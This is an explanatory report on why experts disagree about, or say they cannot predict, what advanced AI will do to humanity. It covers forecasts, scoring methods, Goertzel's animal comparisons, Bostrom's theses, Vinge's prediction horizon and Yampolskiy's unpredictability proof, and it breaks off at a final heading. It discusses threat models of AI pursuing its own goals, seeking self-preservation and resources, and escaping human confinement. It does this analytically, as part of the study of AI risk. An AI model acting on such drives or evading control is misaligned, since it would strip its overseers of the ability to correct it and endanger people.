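# Forecasting what advanced AI will do to humanity, and why experts say they cannot predict it

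## What is being predicted, and how a prediction is judged

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought the term into wide use around 2002, and several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now aim to build AGI. People who build or study AI have published many predictions of what AGI will do to humanity, including probabilities of catastrophe, expert surveys and year-by-year scenarios, though many of these people also say that nobody can know what it will do.

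### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Experts define AGI differently. A World Economic Forum council on AGI, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a working definition that requires a system to handle a range of tasks that call for human-like cognition, but only in "digital settings". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026 that his definition also includes working robotics. A machine that could do any office job but no physical work might therefore count as AGI for the council but not for Hassabis, and whether a forecast of "AGI by 2030" came true could depend on which definition was used.

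Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses a different term, "powerful AI". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

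Superintelligence is a higher threshold. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

An intelligence explosion is one route from AGI to superintelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design better machines, and those would design better ones again. How far the process goes depends on how much each step yields. If each improvement leads on average to *r* further improvements of the same size, the total, counting the first, is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which comes to 2 if *r* is 0.5 and to 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until physics or the supply of chips limits it.

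Amodei wrote that the loop had already started at Anthropic, where AI was writing much of the code, and that within one or two years one generation of AI might build the next without human help. At Davos he added that AI cannot speed up some parts of the loop, such as chip manufacture and training time. Hassabis called fully closing the loop "an unknown". He expected it to work in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer quickly, but was less sure about fields that require physical experiments.

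By December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. AI has also settled famous open problems in mathematics, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. Methods for keeping such systems under control remain imperfect.

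### When, what and with what effect

People who talk about the future of AI often mix up three questions: when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, what it will be able to do, and what it will do to humanity. This report is about the third. Answers to the first two are relevant but do not settle it.

The Davos conversation, which the World Economic Forum published as a transcript, shows how much predictions about AI's timing and capabilities differ from predictions about its consequences. Amodei had predicted a model at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and he thought this would not turn out to be far off. Hassabis stood by even odds of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. He said AI still lacked the ability to come up with a new scientific question or theory, rather than solve an existing problem. Over the next five years,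 he expected some jobs to go and new ones to appear, but he called what happens after AGI arrives "a different question" and "uncharted territory".

The third question is harder because the effect of a capable system depends on its goals, who controls it, and how governments and markets respond. Amodei sorts the dangers into five groups: AI systems acting on harmful goals of their own, people using AI to cause destruction, people using it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. A complete description of the system would help in predicting the first of these. It would help much less in predicting whether a dictator gets hold of the system, or whether a country finds a way to support people whose work has lost its value.

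### Who says that nobody knows

On 26 September 2024, Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Quebec research institute Mila and chairs an international panel on AI safety, testified before a Canadian House of Commons committee studying disinformation. Committee member Matthew Green asked him about the technological singularity, which Green described as a point at which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible, with unforeseeable consequences. The writer Vernor Vinge had made unpredictability central to that idea decades earlier. "Nobody has a crystal ball," Bengio replied. He said researchers disagree among themselves, so the rational course is to think in scenarios, some fantastically good and others terrible, up to human extinction.

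A few minutes earlier, in answer to another member, Bengio had said it was almost certain that people will be able to build machines that surpass them in many areas. He could not say whether this would take years or decades, and he gave no probabilities for the outcome for humanity.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, went further. He told a Canadian Senate committee in February 2026 that most experts believe AI will become more intelligent than people some time in the next 20 years, "and we have no idea what is going to happen then" (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke that same month at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (Angelo, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, 2026). He told the audience that the future of AI "is not going to unfold exactly like anyone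 predicts", according to the transcript on Dailymotion. Before setting out his five dangers, Amodei wrote that "No one can predict the future with complete confidence".

These statements differ in strength. Altman's and Amodei's apply equally to weather forecasts, since no forecast is completely certain or right in every detail. Neither statement is a reason to think that the effects of AI are harder to foresee than next year's harvest. Bengio's reason is that the experts disagree, which is evidence that the field has no settled method, though one of the camps may still be right. Hinton's "no idea" is the strongest. Taken literally, it would rule out calling extinction more or less likely than a golden age. Yet Hinton also told the senators that research on keeping control was urgent, and he predicted massive unemployment in industries such as call centres, so he evidently thinks some outcomes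 are probable enough to act on.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a statement that an event will happen by some date, usually with a probability attached. Hassabis's forecast of even odds by the end of the decade has all three parts, and once people agree on a test for "all the cognitive capabilities", anyone can check in 2030 whether it happened. Many statements that sound like forecasts lack at least one of these parts. Altman said in New Delhi that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity "could" be inside data centres than outside them. He gave a date but no probability, and there is no agreed measure of intellectual capacity, so the claim will be hard to judge.

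A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and it need not have a probability attached. In a short example from his essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine about 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. He writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

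Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty steps, the chance falls to about 12%. It is therefore fairer to judge a detailed scenario by whether each step could plausibly follow from the last, and whether the story includes a danger or an opportunity that planners had missed. It makes little sense to fault the scenario merely because events depart from it somewhere.

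### Risk and deep uncertainty

Since Frank Knight's work in 1921, economists have distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the odds are known. A casino knows the chances on a roulette wheel, and a life insurer has records of millions of deaths, so each can multiply the size of a loss by its probability and set a price. Under deep uncertainty, people have no agreed odds, and they may not agree on how the system works or even which outcomes are possible.

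AI looks like a case of deep uncertainty. The second International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence prepared for governments with contributions from more than 100 experts, says the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI remains "deeply uncertain" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary (*International AI safety report 2026*, 2026) lists a slowdown or plateau before 2030 as one of several possibilities. These statements cover only the technology's progress, which is easier to predict than its effects on humanity.

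Heads of AI laboratories disagree about whether the risk can be given a meaningful number. In a July 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), Hassabis declined to give his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys civilisation or causes something comparably bad. He said a figure would imply "a level of precision that is not there", and would say only that the probability is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. Amodei gives no figure either, but he calls the danger of AI systems acting against human wishes a real risk with "a measurable probability of happening".

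The argument for stating a number anyway is that decisions imply one. A government that spends a great deal to prevent a disaster treats it as more likely than a government that spends nothing does, and a written figure lets others see that assumption and dispute it. Hassabis's own words already rule out zero and, on any ordinary reading, one in a billion. The argument against is that a single figure hides the kind of evidence behind it. An insurer's 10%, based on a long record, will hardly change after one more claim, while a researcher's 10%, based on a chain of arguments, might change to 2% or 40% after one surprising experiment. Someone who sees only "10%" cannot tell which kind it is. A range with a note on what would change it keeps more of this information, but ranges are harder to score.

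### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and measuring it takes many forecasts. A forecaster who gives each of 100 events a 70% chance is well calibrated at that level if 70 of them happen.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. In a town where it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. Suppose another says "60%" on 40 of those days, and it rains on 24 of them, and says "10%" on the other 60, and it rains on 6. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and is far more helpful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

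The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, captures the difference. In its simplest form it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Over the 100 days, the forecaster who always says "30%" averages 0.21 and the other averages 0.15. The scores for a single event are as follows.

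| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Squaring the gap penalises confident mistakes heavily. It also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect an average score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating or by hedging towards 50%.

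All of this depends on averaging over many predictions, but the effect of AGI on humanity is a single case. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% and another at 10%, and the century ends without one. The first expert gets the better score, 0.0001 against 0.01. But the first gave this outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.1. An observer who began by thinking the two experts equally likely to be right should now give the first about a 52% chance. If there were many independent events of the same kind, the factor would multiply with each one, and it would pass 20 to 1 after 32 of them without a catastrophe.

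A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, favouring the second expert by 10 to 1. It would not prove the first wrong, because events with a 1% chance sometimes happen, and if the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to judge the forecasts. Researchers can still test forecasters on AI questions that resolve within a few years, but the Brier scores alone cannot show whether skill at those questions carries over to forecasting the fate of humanity.

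## Ben Goertzel's comparison with animals

Ben Goertzel is an American mathematician and AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, a term he and Shane Legg brought into wide use. According to *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*, a TechRadar interview from late 2024, he and his colleagues came up with the phrase while looking for a title for a book he was editing. The book came out in 2005, and he later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. Goertzel now runs SingularityNET, a platform that spreads AI programs over many separately owned computers so that no single company controls them.

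Goertzel is willing to say when AGI will arrive. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, he put human-level AGI one to two decades away, between 2025 and 2035. Futurism reported that he told a conference audience in 2024 that three to eight years seemed quite plausible to him, though there were "known unknowns and probably unknown unknowns". He gives no such range for what AGI will do to humanity. He said in Live Science's *AI is entering an 'unprecedented regime'* (2025) that, from a purely scientific point of view, "all you can conclude is we have no idea".

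### Ants, dogs and squirrels

A comparison attributed to Goertzel likens people predicting AGI to animals predicting human technology. He has made several such comparisons in print and in interviews, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

In the 2015 review, Goertzel writes that powerful AGIs that did not care about people might harm them, or might go somewhere people cannot detect and leave humanity alone. He says people cannot know which, any more than ants can predict the odds that a human civilisation moving onto a new continent will destroy their colonies. In 2024 he told the podcast host John Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that a superintelligence may have complex inner dynamics that people would understand no better than a mouse, a worm or a chimpanzee understands the politics inside Microsoft.

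Many writers on AI risk expect a superintelligence to want to survive and gather resources, whatever its final goal. In another animal comparison, Goertzel likens this to a dog assuming that humans, and all future super-dogs, will mainly want "sex, meat, and running around in the fields".

In the TechRadar interview, Goertzel said he saw no reason for an AI to hate people or enslave them. But when he builds a house, he mows down ant hills and puts squirrels out of their homes, and he could imagine an AI being just as indifferent to people. He made a more hopeful comparison in a 2025 interview with Info-Tech Research Group, *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*. People are in charge of the squirrels in Yellowstone Park, he said, but nobody tells a squirrel which tree to climb. Rangers might step in if a plague broke out. He hopes a superintelligence would treat people the same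 way, stopping wars but letting them decide how to run their schools.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a similar comparison before Goertzel. He imagined a time when "we will be to robots what dogs are to humans", a line that TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents as a warning. Dogs live rather well with humans, unlike battery hens. People have wiped out some species, farmed others, and set aside parks for a few. Even an animal that knew this whole record could not predict its own fate without knowing which kind of human was coming and what that human wanted from the land. The comparison therefore gives no odds for a good or bad outcome, but it does suggest that the outcome would depend mostly on what the stronger party wants.

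Goertzel also drew on human history in a video for Big Think, where he said that the cavemen who took up farming had no idea it would lead to cities and space flight, and that the first speakers of a language did not foresee differential calculus. Unlike his comparison with animals, this argument does not depend on a gap in intelligence. The first farmers had brains much like those of people today, but they lacked thousands of years of later discoveries, each of which depended on earlier ones. If the example is sound, the effects of AGI would be hard to foresee even if AGI never became much more intelligent than its makers.

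### From missing concepts to failed predictions

The animal comparison is more ambitious. Written out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence will exceed people by a gap as large as the one between people and, say, squirrels.
2. A mind on the lower side of such a gap lacks the concepts needed to describe much of what the higher mind wants and does.
3. Nobody can predict what they cannot conceive.
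4. So people cannot predict what a superintelligence will do.

A squirrel watching a hunter raise a rifle sees a person holding a stick. Nothing in its experience connects a stick with death at fifty metres, and it has no way to understand the danger.

The third premise is too strong. Squirrels in city parks learn that people on benches drop food, and they are often right, although they have no idea why people go to parks. Their predictions work only while the future resembles the past, and fail when a construction crew arrives. So a large gap in understanding rules out foreseeing new kinds of action, but still allows predictions based on habit. Such predictions help less with AGI, because nobody has yet observed a superintelligence long enough to learn its habits.

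The objection to the second premise is harder to answer. People have language and mathematics, which let them reason about things they have never encountered and cannot picture. Goertzel told Info-Tech Research Group that human intelligence is not very general, since he could not run a maze in 750 dimensions. But a school pupil can work out that the longest diagonal of a 750-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is the square root of 750, or about 27.4, without being able to picture the cube. Squirrels can do nothing comparable, so people may differ in kind from squirrels in a way that superintelligence would not differ from people.

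The comparison depends on whether the gap between squirrels and people would repeat between people and advanced AI. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that human reasoning is already universal, so a mind with more speed and memory could not have an idea that people were in principle unable to understand. Goertzel would probably reply that speed and memory matter a great deal. He says he can hold only 10 or 15 things in his head before he gets confused. A plan with a million interlocking parts might be understandable one part at a time and still be impossible for any person to foresee as a whole. That would be enough to prevent a prediction, but this ignorance is much more ordinary than the squirrel's, and people can reduce it, for example by working in teams and using computers.

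### Whether intelligence is a ladder

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, rejects the first premise's assumption that minds can be ranked from lower to higher. He compares ranking squirrels, people and superintelligent machines in this way to the ladder of being that naturalists believed in before Darwin. Evolution branches, and other living species are not stages on the way to becoming human. Kelly thinks intelligence likewise consists of many abilities, which each kind of mind combines differently. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which a person could not do.

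If Kelly is right, an AI could be far better than people at designing molecules but no better at guessing how a crowd will react. People would then have some chance of predicting what it would do where its abilities were familiar. A forecaster would also learn very little from hearing that an AI is "smarter than us" without knowing at which tasks.

Despite his animal comparisons, Goertzel partly agrees with Kelly. He writes that "level of intelligence" has no clear definition, and that there may be no single sensible way to rank all possible minds. But he also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who replied to this kind of objection in 2010 that intelligence can be a jumble of abilities, so long as technology can keep improving some of the important ones. A squirrel's memory for acorns does not protect it from a bulldozer. People gained power over other species through a few abilities,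 such as inventing tools and coordinating large groups, and an AI that surpassed people in those could be dangerous even if it were worse at other things. The gap between AI and people could therefore be harmful even if, as Kelly's objection implies, it is uneven and hard to measure.

### Ignorance as a reason for fear

If anything, a squirrel is in more danger from a rifle because it cannot conceive of one and will not run. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues for stopping AI development because of much the same ignorance that Goertzel describes. Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* reports his argument that people will never be able to predict reliably what an AGI can do, that they cannot reliably control it without such predictions, and that the consequences could be catastrophic. He said "the only way to win is not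 to do it," and although he backs a pause in development, he considers no length of pause sufficient.

Control does not always require prediction. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it responds to changes in time and the heater is strong enough to offset the draught. Yampolskiy's worry is reasonable because a superintelligence might act too quickly for people to respond and be too powerful for them to stop. But concluding that an uncontrolled AI would be catastrophic requires a further premise about what it would want, which he and Goertzel say nobody can predict. The argument from ignorance therefore supports only the claim that such an AI could be catastrophic.

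Goertzel and Yampolskiy thus start from nearly the same premise but recommend opposite policies. In the Big Think video, Goertzel compares superhuman AI to a Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. He says an optimist will focus on the good possibilities and a worried person on the bad ones, a remark that applies to his own optimism as much as to anyone's fear.

### "Possible" and "likely" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

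Goertzel mainly objects that the pessimists prove one claim but lead readers to believe another. He made this objection in a 2010 blog post about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the organisation built around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Goertzel had once been its head of research, and he called its central belief the "Scary Idea". He later found the same reasoning, more carefully written, in Bostrom's 2014 book.

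Goertzel reduces the reasoning to three claims: many possible minds would be more powerful than people and indifferent to them; the AGIs that people build, and the later systems descended from them, will be indifferent in this way; and indifferent AGIs will probably do terrible things. He accepts the first claim and uses the comparison with ants to argue that nobody can know whether the third is true. He thinks Bostrom's arguments show that the second *may* be true, but says people at the institute spoke as if it were highly probable or almost certain. They often argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost surely not care about humans. Goertzel grants that this may be so, but replies that the first AGIs won't be picked at random, because engineers will design them and people will teach them.

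He makes the same objection to two of Bostrom's general principles. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel replies that thermodynamics also allows, in principle, a person's head to turn into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Bostrom says this is true of a "broad spectrum" of agents. Goertzel asks whether that means 90% of them or 0.01%, and says nobody knows enough to give even a rough figure.

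He also doubts that self-preservation would win out if AGIs competed with one another. A system that will build only successors that continue its own identity has fewer designs to choose from than a rival that will build whatever successor is most powerful, so the rival should usually win. This is a good reason to doubt that the winners would preserve their own identities. It is less reassuring about what would happen to people, since a contest won by whichever system builds the most powerful successor might leave very little room for anyone else.

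The complaint about "possible" and "likely" is logically correct. Bostrom called one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", and Goertzel observes that it argues only that doom is plausible, and that no chapter asks whether the default outcome is utopia. In *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, a summary of a podcast interview, the writer Calum Chace reports that Goertzel still held this view years later. Read literally, Bostrom seemed to Goertzel to be agnostic about the outcome, and only the tone suggested otherwise.

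Bostrom's defenders have two replies. One is that even an unlikely catastrophe can be worth preventing. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and most governments would spend heavily to avoid that. Goertzel accepts that Bostrom could argue this way, but the argument still requires a probability, or at least a lower bound, and "we cannot rule it out" does not provide one. The other is that Goertzel does what he criticises Bostrom and Yudkowsky for doing when they write "probably" and "almost surely" with only intuitions to support them. A few pages before making that criticism, he writes that the odds of AGI killing everyone are "not that high" and that the odds of AGI protecting people from terrorists with advanced weapons are "pretty high". Unlike some of his opponents, he admits that this is intuition, and says he cannot prove it and nobody can prove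 the opposite.

### The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is their conclusion about any superintelligence built with methods like today's. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody can be certain AGI will not cause human extinction, but he called the leap from that uncertainty to "everybody dies" a failure of imagination.

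Much of Goertzel's reply repeats the essays of 2010 and 2015, including the point about random minds. He adds that a brilliant mind could in theory have a stupid goal, but that in practice certain kinds of mind develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to show more warmth, and humans feel compassion for a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do. He also writes that developers can already influence how language models behave through training, which he takes as a hint that machines can learn values.

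The evidence from animals is weak. Mammals feed and protect their young, and most reptiles do not. Mammals' warmth may come from that way of life, which an AI does not share, and have little to do with intelligence. Humans are also the only species that keeps billions of other animals in factory farms. In the Live Science article, the AI researcher Nell Watson argues the opposite of Goertzel, saying a system might disregard human suffering as most people disregard the suffering of battery hens. Goertzel's example of the house builder supports her case better than his, because the builder is more intelligent than the ants and still flattens their hill.

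Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Goertzel thinks it very unlikely that such an intelligent system would organise itself around such a stupid aim. That view is hard to reconcile with another of his animal comparisons, because if a dog cannot say what people will value, people cannot say which aims a superintelligence will find stupid. The dog comparison counts against forecasts that a superintelligence will be benevolent as much as against forecasts that it will seek resources.

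### Whether "no idea" leaves room for optimism

Goertzel told Koetsier that AGI "probably will be beneficially oriented toward humans", because nearly everyone building it wants that. This prediction is as hard to reconcile with his "no idea" as Hinton's predictions were with Hinton's. Goertzel's views on the most likely outcome also seem to have varied. Chace reports that he thinks a superintelligence would most likely be indifferent to people. He told TechRadar that indifference like a house builder's was a real possibility, but not an overwhelmingly likely one.

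Some of the conflict disappears when "no idea" is read in context. Goertzel said this was all one could conclude from a purely *scientific* point of view. He may mean only that this is a case of deep uncertainty, in which people have to act on judgement, as they do when they marry or start a company. That position is coherent, but it leaves his optimism with no more scientific support than Yudkowsky's pessimism. He also has a practical motive for being optimistic. He told Live Science that an athlete who wants to win should not dwell on the chance of falling and twisting an ankle. Confidence may well help a runner, but it is much less useful to an engineer who needs to find out whether a bridge will hold.

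Goertzel's best answer is that the comparison with animals fails in a crucial respect, because people are designing AGI, whereas squirrels did not design people. He says this gives people more control over AGI than they have over their own children, though he allows that part of the result will be spontaneous and unpredictable. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he says builders can choose the system's architecture, who owns and controls it, and the work it does while it is first learning. He thinks a system that spends its early years teaching children and caring for patients should turn out better than one that serves an army or maximises a company's profits.

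This answer requires only that some choices make a good outcome more likely than others, which Goertzel can claim without knowing the odds. Similarly, a doctor can advise a smoker to stop without knowing how long she will live. But Goertzel cannot mean "no idea" literally, because anyone who knows what improves the odds knows something about how AGI will behave.

The strength of this answer depends on whether the starting conditions last. In 2015, when Goertzel went through the core beliefs of Bostrom and Yudkowsky and said which he shared, he tended to agree that an AGI with human-friendly goals, left free to modify itself, would very probably end up pursuing different ones. This does not alarm him, because he regards the first goals as scaffolding and expects an AGI that grew up cooperating with people to keep developing in contact with them. But he also writes that simpler minds nearby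 necessarily cannot predict such development. If he is right, builders have the most influence at the start, but nobody can predict how much of that influence will last.

His evidence on ownership is thin too. He favours open-source development, in which anyone can read, copy and change the code, and told Big Think that Linux, an open-source operating system, has fewer bugs than Windows. He called extending this to AGI a "gut feel". Dictators and terrorists could also use open code, a risk he accepts because he thinks they will move more slowly than the worldwide community of developers. In 2025 he told Info-Tech Research Group that no analytical theory settles whether an open network is safer than a government project. He has a stake in the answer because he has built his own organisations around the open approach.

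Goertzel is most specific about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, which he thinks could last weeks or years but not decades. He expects machines to take over most jobs during that time. He told Info-Tech Research Group that voters in the United States would then elect politicians who promised them a basic income, but that nobody would pay for one in sub-Saharan Africa, where he has run an AI office since 2013. He fears that the resulting poverty would lead to terrorism and give leaders in rich countries an excuse for a crackdown. These forecasts may be wrong, but they are about people whose motives he can understand, and economists and historians can check them against what happened when people lost their livelihoods in the past.

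## Predicting an agent more intelligent than oneself

Goertzel used animals to argue that people cannot foresee what a superior mind will do. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had reached a similar conclusion from a problem in his own writing. In the 1960s he published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence. The obvious sequel was a story about the first human given the same treatment. Vinge tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", according to a passage by Vinge that opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong. An author who writes that a character designed a starship overnight cannot show readers the design without being able to produce it.

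### Vinge's prediction horizon

Vinge turned this into a claim about history. In a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compared the arrival of greater intelligences to the centre of a black hole. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that authors who extrapolated carefully from known technology now felt "an opaque wall across the future". This is his prediction horizon, a point beyond which human extrapolation fails because minds greater than ours shape events. For example, someone who projects economic growth assumes that inventions will keep arriving at roughly the rate human researchers produce them. Once something more intelligent does the inventing, forecasters have no record from which to estimate the new rate.

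Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He made ordinary forecasts for the years before it, such as the automation of higher and higher levels of work. He also thought that people could not keep a much faster mind confined, and that human extinction was one possible result of its arrival. But he wrote that he had only analogies to offer for what would happen a month or two afterward.

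Vinge had predicted a good deal about a future he described as hidden behind an opaque wall, and in September 1998 members of the Extropians email list, where futurists discussed such ideas, pressed him on it. One of them, the economist Robin Hanson (1998), wrote in *Singularity* that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that his more careful phrase was "qualitatively less understandable". Finney (1998) pointed out that a butterfly that avoids all large animals has predicted the one thing about people that matters to it. In the same debate Vinge ranked several futures by likelihood, while calling it foolish to bet on them. He ranked a very fast rise of superhuman intelligence first, and a future in which people never learn to manage complicated software and no singularity happens second.

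Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for the idea of smart contracts, thought that a point past which nobody can predict would be nothing new. By that definition, the stock market and most of the weather have always been singularities. Szabo is right that people already live with a great deal they cannot predict, but they can predict much of it in outline. Nobody knows whether share prices will rise tomorrow, but investors know roughly how much prices tend to move in a day. Vinge worried that people would be unable to predict even the outline, including whether shares or humans would still exist.

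Szabo also observed that few people in the 1440s foresaw a society in which most people could read, and few in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution. People of ordinary intelligence brought about both changes. If history has always been this hard to predict, Vinge needs a reason to think that greater intelligence adds a new kind of difficulty.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, who wants AI development to stop, has tried to supply that reason. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof by contradiction:

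1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. By definition a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof rules out only a person who can predict *every* decision. Someone who could foresee nine decisions in ten would not match the superintelligence, so there would be no contradiction. Yampolskiy accepts this. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and adds that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. According to *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), the paper's later title refers to predicting "All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

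The inference that someone who can predict an agent's decisions could also make them is mostly sound. It fails when the predictor learns of a decision without working it out, as when a surgeon tells a patient what she will do. It also fails when the predictor cannot carry out the decision. But a person who could work out in advance what the surgeon would do in every operation would know as much about surgery as she does, even if they lacked the manual skill to operate.

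It is less certain that someone who can make the same decisions as an agent is as smart as that agent. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by a fixed procedure. In a comment on *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI reference site Arbital, a reader points out that a person could in theory carry out the same procedure on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A clerk examining one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its computation, and might still be a poor chess player despite getting every move right.

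Yampolskiy could repair the proof by requiring the prediction to arrive in time to be useful. Similarly, in Arbital's version the programmer gives up only the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". With these limits, the conclusion is about what people can predict unaided and in time, and no longer follows from the definition of superintelligence alone.

### Running a copy or reading the design

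The quickest way to predict a program is to run a second copy. If both copies receive the same inputs, including any random numbers, they give the same outputs. But a copy run in a laboratory today can't receive the messages and prices that the working system will receive months from now. If the system is dangerous, running a copy may be dangerous too.

The alternative is to study the agent's design, but a theorem seems to stand in the way. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces it to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a particular property. The result also applies to safety.

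Rice's theorem rules out only a test that works on all programs, however, and engineers need to know about the one they are building. They can choose a design partly because it is easy to check, and programmers have proved many individual programs correct. Today's AI systems are very hard to check because they consist of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers can interpret only some of what those numbers do. Better research could reduce this serious obstacle, though it could not remove the limit set by the theorem.

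Even if Yampolskiy's proof worked, it would show only that a smarter agent's specific actions cannot be predicted. A strong chess program's next move is certain to be legal, even though nobody can reliably say which move it will be. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes a "100% safe AI" impossible forever, but this does not follow, because a guarantee of safety only has to exclude harmful actions, which can be done without predicting which action the system will take. However, nobody knows how to write such a guarantee for a superintelligence acting in the world at large, where even listing the harmful actions is very hard.

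He also cites evidence that some things remain predictable when the details are not. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied simple computer models in which the only way to find the exact state at a later time is to run every step. They could still predict the large-scale patterns in some of these models with a much simpler calculation.

### Chess and Vingean uncertainty

Vingean uncertainty is the state of being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions but able to predict some of their results. Although the concept is named after Vinge, it rejects his early view that people can know nothing about minds greater than their own.

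Chess players have a formula for the predictable part. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If the stronger player's rating is higher by *D* points, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.91, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. With an 800-point gap, the expected score is 0.99. A program rated 3,600 has an expected score of 0.99999 against a club player rated 1,600. The club player would have very little idea what the program would play on most turns, and would almost certainly lose.

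Someone can know the result of a series of moves without knowing the moves. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this by inventing a second player, RandomBlue. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using the same probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but Deep Blue will probably win and RandomBlue will soon lose its queen.

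A strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while a strange move by Deep Blue is probably better than the one the observer favoured. A list of probabilities for Deep Blue's next move therefore leaves out something the observer knows, which is that Deep Blue selects moves for their tendency to win.

The difficulty of predicting a more intelligent agent disappears in very simple games. A careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can surprise them by playing better.

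### What the chess example assumes

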